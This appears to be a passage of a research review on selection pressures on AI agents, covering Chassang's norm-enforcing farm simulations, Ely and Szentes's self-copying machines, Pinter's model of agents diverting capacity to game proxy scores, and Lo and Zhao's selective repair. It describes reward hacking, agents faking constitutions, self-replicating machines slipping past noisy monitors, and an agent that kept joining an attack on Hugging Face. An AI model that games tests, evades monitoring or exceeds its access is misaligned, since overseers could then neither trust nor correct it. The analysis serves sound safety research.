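Chassang solves this with a farm that follows every rule in the chain, plus a final rule to refuse trade with any farm that doesn't follow all the rules, including this one. He calls such a farm an altruistic norm enforcer. A farm that drops any of these rules loses its trade with all the norm enforcers, so every rule is enforced.

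Let u be the share of selfish farms and s the fraction of beer that norm enforcers send to humans. A norm enforcer trades only with its own kind and invests (1 − s)(1 − u) on average. A selfish farm can trade only with other selfish farms, and invests u. Norm enforcers therefore grow faster as long as

u < (1 − s)/(2 − s)

If norm enforcers share half their beer, the norm collapses when more than a third of farms are selfish. With 30 selfish farms among 100, a norm enforcer invests 0.35 and a selfish farm 0.30, so the selfish farms decline. The norm collapses with 40 selfish farms, because a norm enforcer then invests 0.30 and a selfish farm 0.40. More generous norms collapse more easily. Norm enforcers that share 10% of their beer can withstand a population that is up to 47% selfish, but those that share 90% can withstand only 9%.

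The argument doesn't depend on who receives the beer. A population that sent half of its beer to one company, and refused to trade with farms that didn't, would be just as stable. Such a population could also be hard to improve. In one version of the rule, farms refuse any partner whose rules differ from their own, which would exclude farms with better rules as well as those with worse ones. In another, they refuse only partners that are laxer in at least one respect. Enforcing rules this way makes it more important to get the first constitution right.

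### Repeated mutation

Surviving one small invasion is a weak test if farms keep changing type, because several selfish farms will occasionally appear close together and win a few plots by luck, and their share may then pass one third.

To study this, Chassang considers N farms that are all either norm enforcers or selfish, with one farm replaced at a time. Changes of type are very rare and equally likely in both directions. The population then spends almost all its time in one of two states, all norm enforcers or all selfish. How much time it spends in each depends on how often a single newcomer of the other type takes over:

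- A selfish newcomer among norm enforcers takes over with probability 1/(2 − s)ᴺ⁻¹.
- A norm enforcer among selfish farms takes over with probability ((1 − s)/(2 − s))ᴺ⁻¹.

With ten farms and sharing of one half, the first probability is about 1 in 38 and the second is 1 in 19,683. Selfish takeovers are 512 times as likely, so in the long run the population consists of norm enforcers only about 0.2% of the time.

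The odds are so uneven because growth favours selfish farms once they make up one third of the population, but favours norm enforcers only once they make up two thirds. Until then, norm enforcers give away half their beer and can rarely find a partner they will accept.

With more farms, the long-run share of norm enforcers is even smaller, but the population takes much longer to reach it. With 100 farms, only about one selfish newcomer in 270 quadrillion would take over, so a large population of norm enforcers would last longer than anyone needs if newcomers appeared one at a time. The result matters more in practice when populations are small or when many agents change at once, as they might after a faulty update.

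### Enforcers that wait until they are numerous

Norm enforcers do badly in a minority because they keep paying for a norm that they cannot enforce. Chassang therefore considers "pragmatic" norm enforcers, which change their behaviour as their share of the population, p, rises. If full sharing means sending half the beer to humans, they can follow this schedule:

| Share of farms that are pragmatic | Trade | Beer sent to humans |
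|---|---|---|
| Below one half | With anyone | None |
| One half to two thirds | Only with each other | None |
| Above two thirds | Only with each other | Rises to one half |

While pragmatic farms are a minority, they behave exactly like selfish ones and grow at the same rate. Once they are at least half of the population, they lose no more trade by refusing outsiders than the outsiders lose. Sharing requires a larger majority. If pragmatic farms are a fraction p of the population, one that shares a fraction s invests (1 − s)p, and a selfish farm invests 1 − p. The pragmatic farm can therefore share without growing more slowly than the selfish one only when p is at least 1/(2 − s). For s = 1/2 this threshold is two thirds, the same tipping point as before.

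A pragmatic farm is therefore never at a disadvantage. Chassang proves that if mutation is rare and symmetric, then in the long run all farms are pragmatic and share in full at least half of the time. The proportion can be much higher: if ten farms start refusing outsiders at 50%, start sharing at 85% and share half their beer from 95%, the takeover formula gives about 99%, compared with 0.2% for norm enforcers that never adjust. Pragmatic farms also did much better than the others when Chassang added plain altruists to the model as a third type.

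### Farms run by a language model

Chassang also ran the game with 100 farms, using a language model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, to make all their decisions. Each farm had a constitution of up to ten short principles, which its trading partner could read. All the farms in a run started with the same constitution. Each run lasted 100 rounds, with 40 farms replaced in every round. Chassang did ten runs with each starting constitution.

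The constitution was also the farm's only memory, so a farm had to record there which colours of seed gave the best yields. After each round, every farm had a 25% chance that the model would rewrite one of its ten slots from scratch, using only the events of that round. The model then revised the whole list, with instructions to keep existing principles and add new observations.

The plain altruists' constitution told them to return at least half of their beer to humans. Enforcers also rejected partners that didn't commit to returning at least 40%, and norm enforcers rejected partners without a similar rule about their own partners. These are the averages over whole runs:

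| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Units sent to humans | Units brewed | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Refusing selfish partners helped humans, who got 44% more beer from the enforcers than from the altruists. The stricter norm may not have helped them further. Norm enforcers turned down so many trades that their total was smaller, and although they gave humans a larger share of it, the extra 60 units could easily be due to chance. Pragmatic farms turned down just as many trades as norm enforcers but sent humans about a quarter more beer, a difference on the border of statistical significance.

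Sharing declined under every constitution. By the last 20 rounds, the farms that began as altruists, enforcers or norm enforcers were sending humans only about 6% of their beer. The pragmatic farms sent a larger share throughout, but it also fell. The farms' commitments to humans weakened, became conditional or were replaced by notes about seeds, though few farms became purely selfish all at once. Farms also kept refusing trades after they had largely stopped sharing, so the norm still harmed humans while bringing them little benefit.

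Ten runs per constitution with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, gave the same ranking, and pragmatic farms sent humans 34% of their beer. With gpt-5-mini, Chassang tried two methods of choosing which principle to rewrite, running each constitution once per method. Pragmatic farms did best both times. Norm enforcers sent humans more beer than ordinary enforcers with one method and less with the other.

### How much of the decline was selection

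It is hard to say how much of the decline came from selection, because Chassang's simulation has no run that isolates the effect of rewriting. Pilgrim and colleagues did such a run by removing money from their arithmetic market. If all ten slots were equally likely to be rewritten, any given principle would be overwritten in 2.5% of farms per round. At that rate, half of the farms would lose their promise to humans in about 27 rounds, even if keeping it did not put them at a disadvantage.

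Repetition might also explain part of the enforcers' success. Their constitutions mention returning beer to humans in more than one principle, so a farm that lost one of those principles could still be guided by another. Assigning vacant plots at random would help separate the effect of repetition from that of the refusals. If enforcers still shared for longer than altruists did, the refusals couldn't be the whole reason.

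The experiment also tests a gentler rule than the one in the theorem. Its pragmatic farms returned half of their beer when their partner was committed to sharing, and 30% when it wasn't. They didn't know how many other farms were pragmatic, but they saw what share of all beer had gone to humans in the previous round. If it was below 40%, they accepted any partner that gave humans something. Under their constitution, they should never have stopped sharing entirely. The results support the general idea of easing off under pressure more than they support the particular thresholds.

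### Hidden rules

Farms can refuse selfish partners only if they can recognise them. The game assumes complete transparency, meaning that each farm knows its partner's type before they trade. Suppose instead that some selfish farms copy the norm enforcers' constitution but ignore it, and that other farms detect each of these frauds with probability d. While frauds are rare, each completes a fraction 1 − d of its trades and invests all the beer. An honest farm completes all its trades and invests a fraction 1 − s of the beer. The frauds therefore spread if d is less than s.

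A population that gives half of its output to humans has to catch more than half of the frauds, while one that gives 10% has to catch only one in ten. False alarms increase the share of frauds that farms have to catch. If each honest farm wrongly rejects 10% of its honest partners, only 81% of honest trades go through, and farms that share half their beer have to catch about 60% of the frauds.

Developers can publish a constitution, as Anthropic has for Claude. But Chassang notes that it may be much harder to check that a model consults it at every important decision, especially if the evidence would reveal a firm's trade secrets. He suggests that agents could instead judge each other by their past choices. Developers could also train agents to recognise bad behaviour in other agents, keep evidence of it and report it in a form that people can use. These records would help when agents deal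 with each other repeatedly, but a new agent would not have any.

### Farms that don't need partners

Refusing to trade with a selfish farm hurts it only if it needs the trade. Suppose one company buys a barley farm and a hops farm and brews its own beer, but makes only 60% as much as two specialists would. It keeps all its beer, so for each farm it can invest 60% of what a specialist produces. Norm enforcers give away half their beer, so they can invest only 50%. The company therefore grows faster even if nobody trades with it. In general, a self-sufficient farm outgrows the enforcers if its output, as a fraction of a specialist's, is greater than 1 − s, where s is the share that enforcers give away.

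Chassang accepts that agents cannot police one another if production becomes heavily concentrated. He adds that a few companies might supply most of the language models while the agents built on them remain numerous and separate. These agents would still need to trade, but they might not judge independently, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

A lone refusal can achieve little when the agents that continue have plenty of others to work with, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face. One agent noted that others were gaining access to the company's systems and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." Another carried on, reasoning that its task was impossible and that its peers were doing the same.

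### Changes that mostly go one way

Chassang considers it optimistic to assume that selfish farms become norm enforcers as often as norm enforcers become selfish. A farm has many more ways to weaken or forget a principle about humans than to rediscover it. A language model might sometimes bring one back, since its training data includes plenty about charity and business ethics, but probably less often than it would lose one.

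When changes are symmetric, the ten pragmatic farms share in full about 99% of the time. This falls to about 49% if farms lose the rule 100 times as often as they regain it, and to about 9% if they lose it 1,000 times as often. A larger population would do better if changes remained rare. If changes are frequent, pragmatic farms could fall below half of the population. They would then grow no faster than selfish farms, so selection wouldn't bring them back, and mutation would keep reducing their number.

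Humans in the game only receive beer. They can't restore lost principles or reward the agents that keep them, as people outside the game could. The game is therefore a severe test of what agents can do by themselves, and its results are probably too pessimistic for any economy in which people still choose their agents.

### Copying a rival's strategy

Pragmatic farms follow the older idea that an agent with good aims can gather resources as effectively as anyone else and be generous later. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls one version the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that whatever an unaligned AI system could do to gain influence over the distant future, a group of people with similar resources could do too. They would gain similar influence and could decide later how to use it.

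Suppose unaligned systems control 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned systems, and each group could use the same strategy as those systems. By symmetry, people should end up with about 99% of the influence.

If this is right, selection need not favour selfish aims. An agent that wants a future full of happy people has as much reason to survive and expand as one that wants a future full of its own copies. Christiano thinks selection favours patience instead, because agents that care about the distant future will invest more in shaping it. This challenges Hendrycks less than it seems to, because his definition of selfishness ignores motives, and a patient altruist may behave selfishly in his sense for a long time.

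Christiano does not think the assumption is strictly true, but he considers it a good enough approximation to start from. He lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important, in his view, is that people may not know how to align powerful AI systems, in which case they cannot use those systems to copy anyone's strategy. Several others would remain even if they did know:

- People are fragile. An unaligned system could threaten them with an engineered plague, and they might have no equivalent threat to make.
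- A small group could threaten to destroy everything unless it received half. A majority that wants the world to survive cannot credibly do the same.
- Reckless agents can take gambles that cautious ones would refuse.
- Some values may be easier to persuade people of than others, however good the arguments.
- Agents with simple, explicit goals may find it easier to combine their efforts.

The exception closest to the farming game is that people also care about the present. Suppose unaligned systems hold 1% of the world's resources and invest all of it, while people hold 99% and invest only a tenth of that, or 9.9%. The unaligned systems would then end up with about 9% of the influence instead of 1%. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss, which a majority could partly recover by taxing those who save. In the farming game the loss recurs every round and compounds, so an initial lead of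 99 to 1 doesn't protect the altruists.

He also points out that a majority doesn't have to copy a minority it can stop. While pragmatic farms are few, they copy selfish farms, and once they are numerous, they refuse to trade with selfish farms.

### Values that are a handicap

In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values would survive long-run competition even if people could align AI systems perfectly. He distinguished two problems. In the first, an arms race, both sides would prefer to spend less, so a reliable agreement would help them both. In the second, one side wins because of what it values and doesn't want an agreement.

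His extreme example is a "locust-like" value system, a label he came to regret. Agents with these values want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn up most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for another purpose would have to destroy it to keep up. Offering to slow down together would not work, because these agents like things as they are.

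Selfish farms, which turn all their beer into more farms, are a mild case. Pragmatic farms can safely copy them because beer invested today leads to more beer later. But if the fastest way to expand were to drain the well that humans drink from, a pragmatic farm that did so could not make up for it afterwards. An agent can postpone good conduct when that means giving gifts, but not when it means avoiding irreversible harm.

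Carlsmith allows that a world of such competitors might have some value. They would need great intelligence to build spaceships and outwit rivals, and consciousness or cooperation might survive because it was useful. But he thinks the danger is serious enough that the best futures would probably require limits on competition, such as a ban on creating agents with these values.

He finds the limits frightening too, since whoever enforced them would need great power and might use it badly or prevent useful change. Refusals by many separate farms have the advantage of needing no central ruler. But a large majority that refused to trade with any partner that had different rules could still be oppressive, and nobody could overrule it.

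### What people lose while agents wait

Under the schedule for pragmatic farms, humans get no beer until two thirds of the farms are pragmatic. With 60 pragmatic and 40 selfish farms, humans get none, whereas 60 plain altruists would have sent them 30 of the 100 units brewed. The pragmatic farms may provide more over the long run, but people who need the beer to live cannot wait that long, and no other farm is giving them any in the meantime.

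An agent can easily lose a promise that it doesn't yet have to act on. While pragmatic farms are in the minority, one that has deleted its promise to share later grows just as fast as one that still has it. The unchecked rule at the end of a chain has the same weakness. If enough farms lose the promise during this time, those that keep it may never make up half of all farms, the point at which they start refusing to trade with the others. An observer also couldn't tell the two kinds of farm apart by their behaviour, since both gather resources and give nothing away.

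Agents could also abuse the condition. An agent that decides for itself whether it is too weak to be generous will often have a reason to decide that it is, and selfish agents could encourage this by making themselves seem more numerous. In the simulation, commitments to humans decayed partly by acquiring conditions, and it may be difficult to tell a constitution that decayed in this way from one that was conditional from the start.

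But agents may not have to stop serving people entirely. Chassang's takeover formula can also be applied to farms that always send humans some minimum. Take ten farms again, with sharing that rises above the minimum only when more than 85% of farms are aligned, and reaches one half at 95%:

| Minimum share for humans | When farms refuse outsiders | Time with every farm aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Always | 0.2% |
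| 50% | Only when they are at least half | 20% |
| 30% | Only when they are at least half | 84% |
| 10% | Only when they are at least half | 98% |
| None | Only when they are at least half | 99% |

Relaxing the refusals makes a large difference even if the farms never reduce what they give. Guaranteeing humans 10% at all times lowers the share of time that every farm is aligned by only about one percentage point. But if mutation makes farms lose the rule 100 times as often as they regain it, the guarantee lowers that share from about 49% to 29%. Whether the guarantee is worth this reduction depends on how badly people would fare with nothing.

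## How far market prices restrain misaligned agents

The farms in Chassang's game restrain one another by refusing to trade, whereas an ordinary market relies on prices. A firm that pays for its agents' computing loses money when they waste it, so it has a reason to stop buying wasteful agents. Two economic models test how well this protects people. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024), the protection fails unless buyers can see exactly what each machine's software will do. In Pinter's model, prices can keep misbehaviour low even though owners cannot control their agents.

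Both are models of general equilibrium. An economy is in general equilibrium when every firm and household is doing the best it can at current prices, and supply equals demand in every market. The first welfare theorem says that in a competitive economy without externalities, nobody in such an equilibrium can gain unless someone else loses, even if nobody means well.

However, prices can restrain misaligned agents only if those prices reflect what people want. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that agents shopping on people's behalf will sometimes buy the wrong things. In a large market, these mistakes don't distort prices if they are independent and average out to zero, but copies of one AI model tend to make the same mistakes. The two economic models leave out this problem and cover production.

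### Machines that build machines

In Ely and Szentes's economy, machines use electricity to produce consumer goods or new machines. Each machine lasts one round. Its software fixes how many new machines it builds before it makes anything for people, and it copies that software onto each new machine. People decide how much electricity a machine gets but can't change its software.

Suppose H machines share 100 units of electricity and produce 400H/(H + 100) units of output. People do best with 100 machines, which produce 200 units. Half of this output replaces the old machines and people consume the other half, so an efficient machine builds exactly one copy of itself. When every market clears, a machine, a unit of electricity and a unit of consumer goods all cost the same, say $1.

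Suppose a copying error creates a few machines that build 1.2 copies each and so make only 0.8 units of consumer goods. If buyers can tell exactly what software a machine has, each type can have its own price. Suppose nobody will pay anything for the new type. A firm that runs one then spends $1 on electricity and earns only $0.80, all from consumer goods. It would lose $0.20, so it leaves the machine unplugged and the type dies out.

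Transparency makes this outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it. If both types sold for $1, a firm would break even with either, and the type that builds more copies would spread. Ely and Szentes prove that prices that protect people exist, but they don't prove that a market will reach them.

If buyers can't tell the types apart at all, both sell for the same price and get the same electricity. The new type grows by 20% per round and displaces the efficient one. A type that builds 1.3 copies can then displace that one, and so on. This is what people could consume at different stages if every machine were of one type and owners could scrap surplus machines for free:

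| Copies each machine builds | Units left for people |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 1.2 | 82 |
| 1.5 | 60 |
| 2 | 34 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 0 |

Ely and Szentes prove that in the only evolutionarily stable equilibrium, machines build only machines. In their version, scrapping a machine is not free, and this example would end with 300 machines, each with just enough electricity to build one copy. Chassang notes that humans remain in charge in this model, unlike in the farming game. Humans can unplug the machines at any point, but consumption still collapses.

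In the model's end state, firms run machines that make nothing anyone will pay for, only because machines and electricity have become free. A small running cost would make them stop. Consumer goods still would not return, because nobody in the model can write efficient software again. But since such a small change would alter the end state, the drift away from efficiency is more believable than the exact end point.

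### Why small deviations escape

Ely and Szentes consider the intermediate case the most realistic. Buyers cannot inspect a machine's software, but they see a noisy signal of how many copies its maker built. The signal is the true number plus an error between −a and a. For an efficient machine the true number is 1, so its signal lies between 1 − a and 1 + a, and buyers treat every signal in that range as normal.

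A type that builds h copies, where h is above 1, will sometimes produce a reading above 1 + a. The worst that can happen to it is that owners then destroy all the copies. If G(x) is the probability that the error is below x, the type multiplies each round by at least

h × G(1 + a − h)

For an efficient machine this equals 1. If h = 1 + δ, where δ is the number of extra copies, the gain is proportional to δ. The penalty is the chance that the error falls within δ of its upper limit, because otherwise the reading still looks normal. If errors that large are rare, the penalty shrinks much faster than δ.

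For example, suppose the error lies between −a and a, where a = 0.1, and its probability density peaks at an error of zero and falls in a straight line to zero at either end. The chance of detection is then δ²/(2a²), or 50δ². This penalty is second-order because it depends on the square of δ.

| Extra copies | Chance of detection | Change in numbers per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% | +0.1% |
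| 1% | 0.5% | +0.5% |
| 2% | 2% | −0.04% |
| 5% | 12.5% | −8% |
| 10% | 50% | −45% |

A type with 1% extra copies gains ten times as much as one with 0.1%, but owners catch it a hundred times as often. More accurate readings lower the percentage of extra copies at which a type starts to shrink, but never to zero. If the error were at most 0.01, types with less than about 0.02% extra copies would still spread. Ely and Szentes conclude that the efficient equilibrium is unstable whenever the readings are imperfect. Ely was still presenting this result two years after the first draft, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Atkinson Memorial Lecture 2025* (2025).

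The proof needs very large errors to be very rare. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, owners would have a 5% chance of catching a type with 1% extra copies, and that type would die out. Ely and Szentes exclude this case by assuming that the error's probability density is continuous, so it falls to zero at the ends of the error's range. Their result therefore covers many kinds of imperfect monitoring, but not all.

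### Large mutations, audits and resets

Large mutations are easier to stop. In the table, any type that builds over 2% too many copies dies out, and rewriting a prompt or retraining a model could easily change behaviour by more than that. But this protection disappears if the error in the readings has no upper limit, as with a bell curve. Any reading could then have come from an efficient machine, and buyers in the model always assume it did. Real buyers who knew that bad machines existed would be more suspicious. On the other hand, a large change to the software might let a machine falsify its own reading, which the model doesn't allow.

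Even when small deviations spread, they may spread slowly. The fastest-growing type in the example builds about 1% too many copies and would need about 1,400 rounds to grow from one machine in a thousand to half of them. If readings were ten times as accurate, the fastest-growing type would need about 138,000 rounds. Neither would matter much at one round a year, but at one round a minute, close to the pace that Hendrycks thinks possible, 1,400 rounds take less than a day.

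A regulator could also be stricter than the market and scrap the copies whenever the reading was above 1.09 instead of 1.10. It would wrongly scrap the output of one efficient machine in 200, so efficient machines would multiply by 0.995 each round. A type with 1% extra copies would lose its output 2% of the time and multiply by 0.990. Even a type with 0.1% extra copies would do slightly worse than the efficient one. Designers would have to let every machine build a few spare copies to replace the scrapped ones, but selection would no longer favour building more than that.

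Buyers have no reason to be this strict. As long as nearly all machines are efficient, a buyer who rejects a machine with a reading of 1.095 is almost certainly giving up a good one, while most of the benefit of rejecting it goes to other people. Monitoring by buyers therefore has a positive externality, and a market will provide too little of it.

Owners who could change the software could cancel the 0.5% advantage of the fastest-growing type by reinstalling the original software on one machine in 200, chosen at random, each round. They would not need to detect anything, but they would need a copy of the original that they could trust, and someone would have to pay for the work.

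Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), commenting on an early draft, suggested that rising costs might slow machines that only copy themselves. It also pointed out that humans' only response to a mutant was to destroy it, and proposed better contracts between humans and machines. But contracts can influence only machines that respond to rewards, and these machines follow a fixed rule.

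### An agent that weighs profit against a score

The agents in Pinter's model respond to rewards. Each firm gives an agent some computing capacity, which the agent divides between useful work and an unauthorised task that earns it a "proxy score". For instance, a coding agent might put effort into passing its tests without writing software that works. The owner knows what the agent values but can't control how it uses the capacity.

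The agent chooses how much capacity to divert, b, so as to maximise

m(X) Π(A − b; p, w) + f(b)

The symbols mean the following:

- A is the firm's total capacity, so A − b is what remains for useful work. Pinter calls this a.
- Π is the firm's profit before any disaster, given the price of its product, p, and the wage, w.
- f(b) is the proxy score, equal to ψ log(1 + b/b₀). The weight ψ measures how much the agent values the score, and b₀ sets how quickly further diversion stops adding to it.
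- X is total diversion by all the agents in the economy.
- m(X) is the share of profit that firms can expect to keep. A disaster that hits everyone occurs with probability q(X) = 1 − e^(−ξX) and leaves a fraction ρ of all income, so m = 1 − q + ρq. The larger ξ is, the faster diversion raises the risk.

If the agent diverts anything, it continues until one more unit would cost as much as it gains:

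m(X) Πₐ = ψ/(b₀ + b)

Here Πₐ is the extra profit from one more unit of useful capacity, and the right-hand side is the extra score from one more unit of diversion.

Each agent is too small to noticeably affect wages or the risk of disaster, so it ignores its own contribution to both. Its firm loses the work that the diverted capacity would have done, but the added risk is an externality that falls on every firm and worker.

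### Why diversion limits itself

When agents divert capacity, less is left for useful work, and firms want fewer workers at the old wage. The number of workers is fixed in the model, so the wage falls until firms employ all of them. Output and profits are lower overall, but cheaper labour makes one more unit of useful work worth more, which gives the agent a reason to stop diverting.

Pinter's main example shows how strong this restraint is. If every agent diverted half its capacity, output would fall by 13%, but the value of another unit of useful capacity would rise by 74%. Even if wages didn't change, it would rise by 59%, because useful capacity would be scarcer within each firm. Wage changes therefore add to the restraint, but most of it would exist without them.

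An agent that puts little weight on its score may divert nothing, so a misaligned objective does not always lead to misaligned behaviour. All of this depends on the agent valuing its firm's profit. If it valued only its score, a fall in wages would make no difference to it.

### How low and high diversion can coexist

The risk of disaster weakens the restraint that market prices place on misaligned agents. A disaster reduces profits but not the proxy score, because an agent keeps the credit for tests it has already passed even if its firm later loses everything. As a disaster seems more likely, useful work becomes worth less to the agent relative to the score. The agent then diverts more effort from useful work to raising its score, which makes a disaster even more likely.

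Expectations can therefore fulfil themselves. Pinter's example has three equilibria, all with the same agents, technology and capacity. It sets A to 1, ψ to 0.023, b₀ to 0.1, ξ to 5 and ρ to 0.01, so a disaster destroys 99% of income. With output at 100 when nobody diverts anything, the equilibria are:

| Capacity diverted | Chance of disaster | Output before any disaster | Income people can expect |
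|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 99 | 86 |
| 35% | 83% | 92 | 16 |
| 87% | 99% | 66 | 1.5 |

If agents expect others to divert 3%, they expect firms to keep about 86 cents of each dollar of profit, so useful work is worth doing. If they expect 87% diversion, they expect firms to keep about two cents, and pursuing the score is more attractive. The equilibrium at 35% is unstable because if agents expected slightly more or less diversion, their responses would move them further from it.

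Small changes in the agents' objectives can therefore have large effects. In this example, agents divert nothing when ψ is below about 0.0167, and only the high-diversion equilibrium remains when ψ is above about 0.0272. Between those values, either a good or a bad outcome can last. If ψ rose past 0.0272 and diversion jumped, bringing ψ back to 0.023 might not reverse the jump, because the high-diversion equilibrium exists there too. The model doesn't describe how an economy would move from one equilibrium to the other.

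The example has more than one equilibrium only because its disaster destroys 99% of income. If the disaster destroyed half, there would be a single equilibrium, with about 2% of capacity diverted. The feedback would also vanish if a disaster cut the agent's score as much as it cut profits. Scoring a coding agent months later, on whether its software still worked, would make its score reflect more of the damage.

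### Too much capacity, or too little

Pinter then lets owners choose how much capacity to install. If there is only one sector and feedback from risk is not too strong, they install too much, for three reasons. First, when all firms expand, wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and encourages diversion. Second, some of the new capacity goes into diversion, which makes a disaster more likely and encourages still more diversion. Third, a disaster does more harm than any one owner takes into account. In a numerical example, owners install 1 unit of capacity, but people would be best off with about 0.86.

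The effect of higher wages on investment disappears if owners hire their workers before the agents divide up the capacity. The two effects that come from risk remain, so a small cut in capacity still helps.

With two sectors, the conclusion can reverse. Suppose people want products that combine software with devices, and the software agents divert 61% of their capacity while the device agents divert 0.25%. Adding capacity to the device sector produces more devices and makes software relatively scarce. The price of software rises, so the software agents shift some capacity back to useful work. Each unit of capacity added to devices lowers total diversion by about 0.02 units and makes people better off. A unit added to software raises diversion by about 0.63 units and makes people worse off.

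In this example, therefore, taxing software capacity would help and taxing device capacity would do harm. Pinter also tried 27 combinations of the weights the two groups of agents give to their scores. Expanding the device sector helped in 25 of them, though it reduced total diversion in only 14. A small equal tax on both sectors helped in all 27, but the benefit may be tiny. In the main example, an equal tax of 10% of the average cost of adding capacity was worth as much to people as a 0.047% rise in consumption.

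The reversal also requires that software and devices cannot easily replace each other. If they can, adding device capacity no longer reduces total diversion. A regulator would need to know a lot about both sectors before taxing only one of them.

### Verification and shared control

Owners in the model can also lower ψ by paying for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to score well with software that doesn't work. Part of the benefit goes to others, which could lead owners to buy too little. But if every firm verifies more, useful output expands and wages rise, so each owner gains less than it expected. Owners would buy slightly too much verification if there were no risk of disaster, but with that risk they could buy too much or too little.

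Moving money from capacity to verification has a clearer effect. Pinter finds that people are better off if all owners shift a little from the amounts they would choose for themselves. Better-behaved agents make up for the lost capacity, so useful output stays almost the same, while diversion falls and a disaster becomes less likely.

Putting many firms' agents under one controller could help or harm. A large controller would take into account that diversion endangers all its clients, which favours useful work. But diversion would also lower the wages its clients pay, giving the controller an incentive to divert that an agent acting for one small firm doesn't have.

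### Parameter values from language models

Pinter had no data on how much capacity real agents divert, and asked language models instead. Four models, one from each of the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok families, each gave three assessments of a hypothetical group of 10,000 software firms over one year. They estimated how much capacity agents would divert if there were no risk of disaster, how likely a disaster would be if agents diverted 10% of capacity, and how much income would remain after one.

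Under the central estimates, every case has a single equilibrium, with diversion between 1% and 6.6% and a chance of disaster between 0.1% and 1.3% a year. The feedback from risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. At these values, a single controller of all the agents would divert more than separate agents do, because the gain from lower wages would outweigh its concern about disaster.

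This is weak evidence that diversion is low, because the models supplied a low estimate as an input and the equations changed it only slightly. The twelve answers came from four models, so they are far from independent, and nobody has checked them against what agents do in real firms. Pinter could not verify the exact versions of the models.

The exercise is more useful for showing which assumptions matter. In the models' pessimistic estimates, the chance of disaster at 10% diversion is as high as 30%, and the share of income that survives is as low as a quarter. Two of the 36 scenarios they described lead to disaster with probabilities of about 68% and 83%. Pinter also found three equilibria using a combination of values that all fall within the ranges one model gave. No model proposed that combination, so it shows only that a high-diversion equilibrium is possible.

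### Why the two models disagree

Prices affect the two models differently because Ely and Szentes let objectives evolve, while Pinter keeps them fixed. In Pinter's model, prices are an incentive because the agent values profit, so it diverts less when useful work becomes more profitable. Ely and Szentes's machines never respond to prices. Prices can only determine which machines get electricity, and only if buyers can tell the machines apart.

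The agents' gain from misbehaving matters just as much. A machine that builds too many machines leaves more descendants, so selection favours it. In Pinter's model, an agent that diverts capacity earns a higher score but makes no copies of itself. If these agents could evolve, and owners copied the agents of the most profitable firms, selection would favour agents that divert less.

That selection might be weak. At the wages in Pinter's main example, a firm whose agent diverts 3% of its capacity earns about 1% less profit than one whose agent diverts none. If profits typically vary by 20% for other reasons, someone would have to compare about 3,200 firms of each kind to distinguish that gap from chance. Small deviations are hard to detect here too, but they don't spread by themselves.

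The two models could therefore describe the same economy on different timescales. Between updates, an agent's objective is roughly fixed, and prices can restrain it if it values its firm's profit. Over many updates, the outcome depends on whether diverted resources help the agent get copied. A coding agent that cheats on a test gains nothing in Ely and Szentes's sense if its developer discards the result, but the cheating gets copied if the developer uses the test to decide which version to train further.

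## Selection by the people who test, fund and repair AI systems

Besides choosing AI systems on price, people affect which ones spread by repairing some after a breakdown and leaving others switched off. Developers also test several versions and build on the one that scores best. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask whether selective repair could favour systems that serve people. Eicher (2026) studies selection by test scores in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*.

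In Lo and Zhao's model, the copies of an AI system belong to a lineage, such as a model family whose copies share weights and infrastructure. In each cycle of training and deployment, an aligned copy spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to humans, while a "self-directed" copy spends everything on making more copies. Alignment is therefore a disadvantage by definition, as it is in Chassang's farming game.

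A fault in the shared weights, a power cut or a coordinated shutdown can also stop every copy at once, with probability p in each cycle. A copy then survives only if people restore it or the lineage can repair itself.

### Why shared benefits are not enough

Suppose lineage A spends a tenth of its resources on public health and lineage B spends nothing. Healthier people build more data centres, which both lineages use, so both grow 5% faster. A still grows 10% less than B in each normal cycle, so after 22 cycles the ratio of A's copies to B's has fallen to a tenth of what it was. If people restore both lineages equally after a failure, A never makes up this loss, and selection favours no alignment at all, however much good A's spending does.

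Selective help changes the result. Say that self-directed copies multiply by 1.2 in a normal cycle and aligned copies by 1.08. A failure occurs in one cycle in 50, and people then restore every aligned copy and no others. These are the prospects of lineages with different mixtures of behaviour:

| Aligned copies | Growth factor, normal cycle | Growth factor, failure | Typical growth per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
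| 0% | 1.20 | 0 | Dies out at the first failure |
| 10% | 1.19 | 0.10 | 13.1% |
| 20% | 1.18 | 0.20 | 13.5% |
| 50% | 1.14 | 0.50 | 12.1% |
| 100% | 1.08 | 1.00 | 7.8% |

Alignment works like insurance here. The fully aligned lineage comes through every failure intact, but it gives up too much output in normal times for that protection. The lineage that is 20% aligned gives up only 2% of its output in normal times.

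The best family of trading agents included both bold and cautious agents for the same reason. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies this idea to agents whose task sometimes conflicts with a rule of conduct.

### The favoured share of alignment

People can't always tell which copies served them. Let s be their accuracy, so that they restore an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. At s = 1/2 they are restoring copies at random. Write r for 2s − 1, the advantage an aligned copy has in being chosen, and k for the lineage's capacity to repair itself as a fraction of the human capacity to repair it. If people give no rewards in normal times, the lineage that grows fastest has an aligned share of

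f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)k/r

A result below zero means no alignment, and a result above one means full alignment. Lo and Zhao name the three terms as follows:

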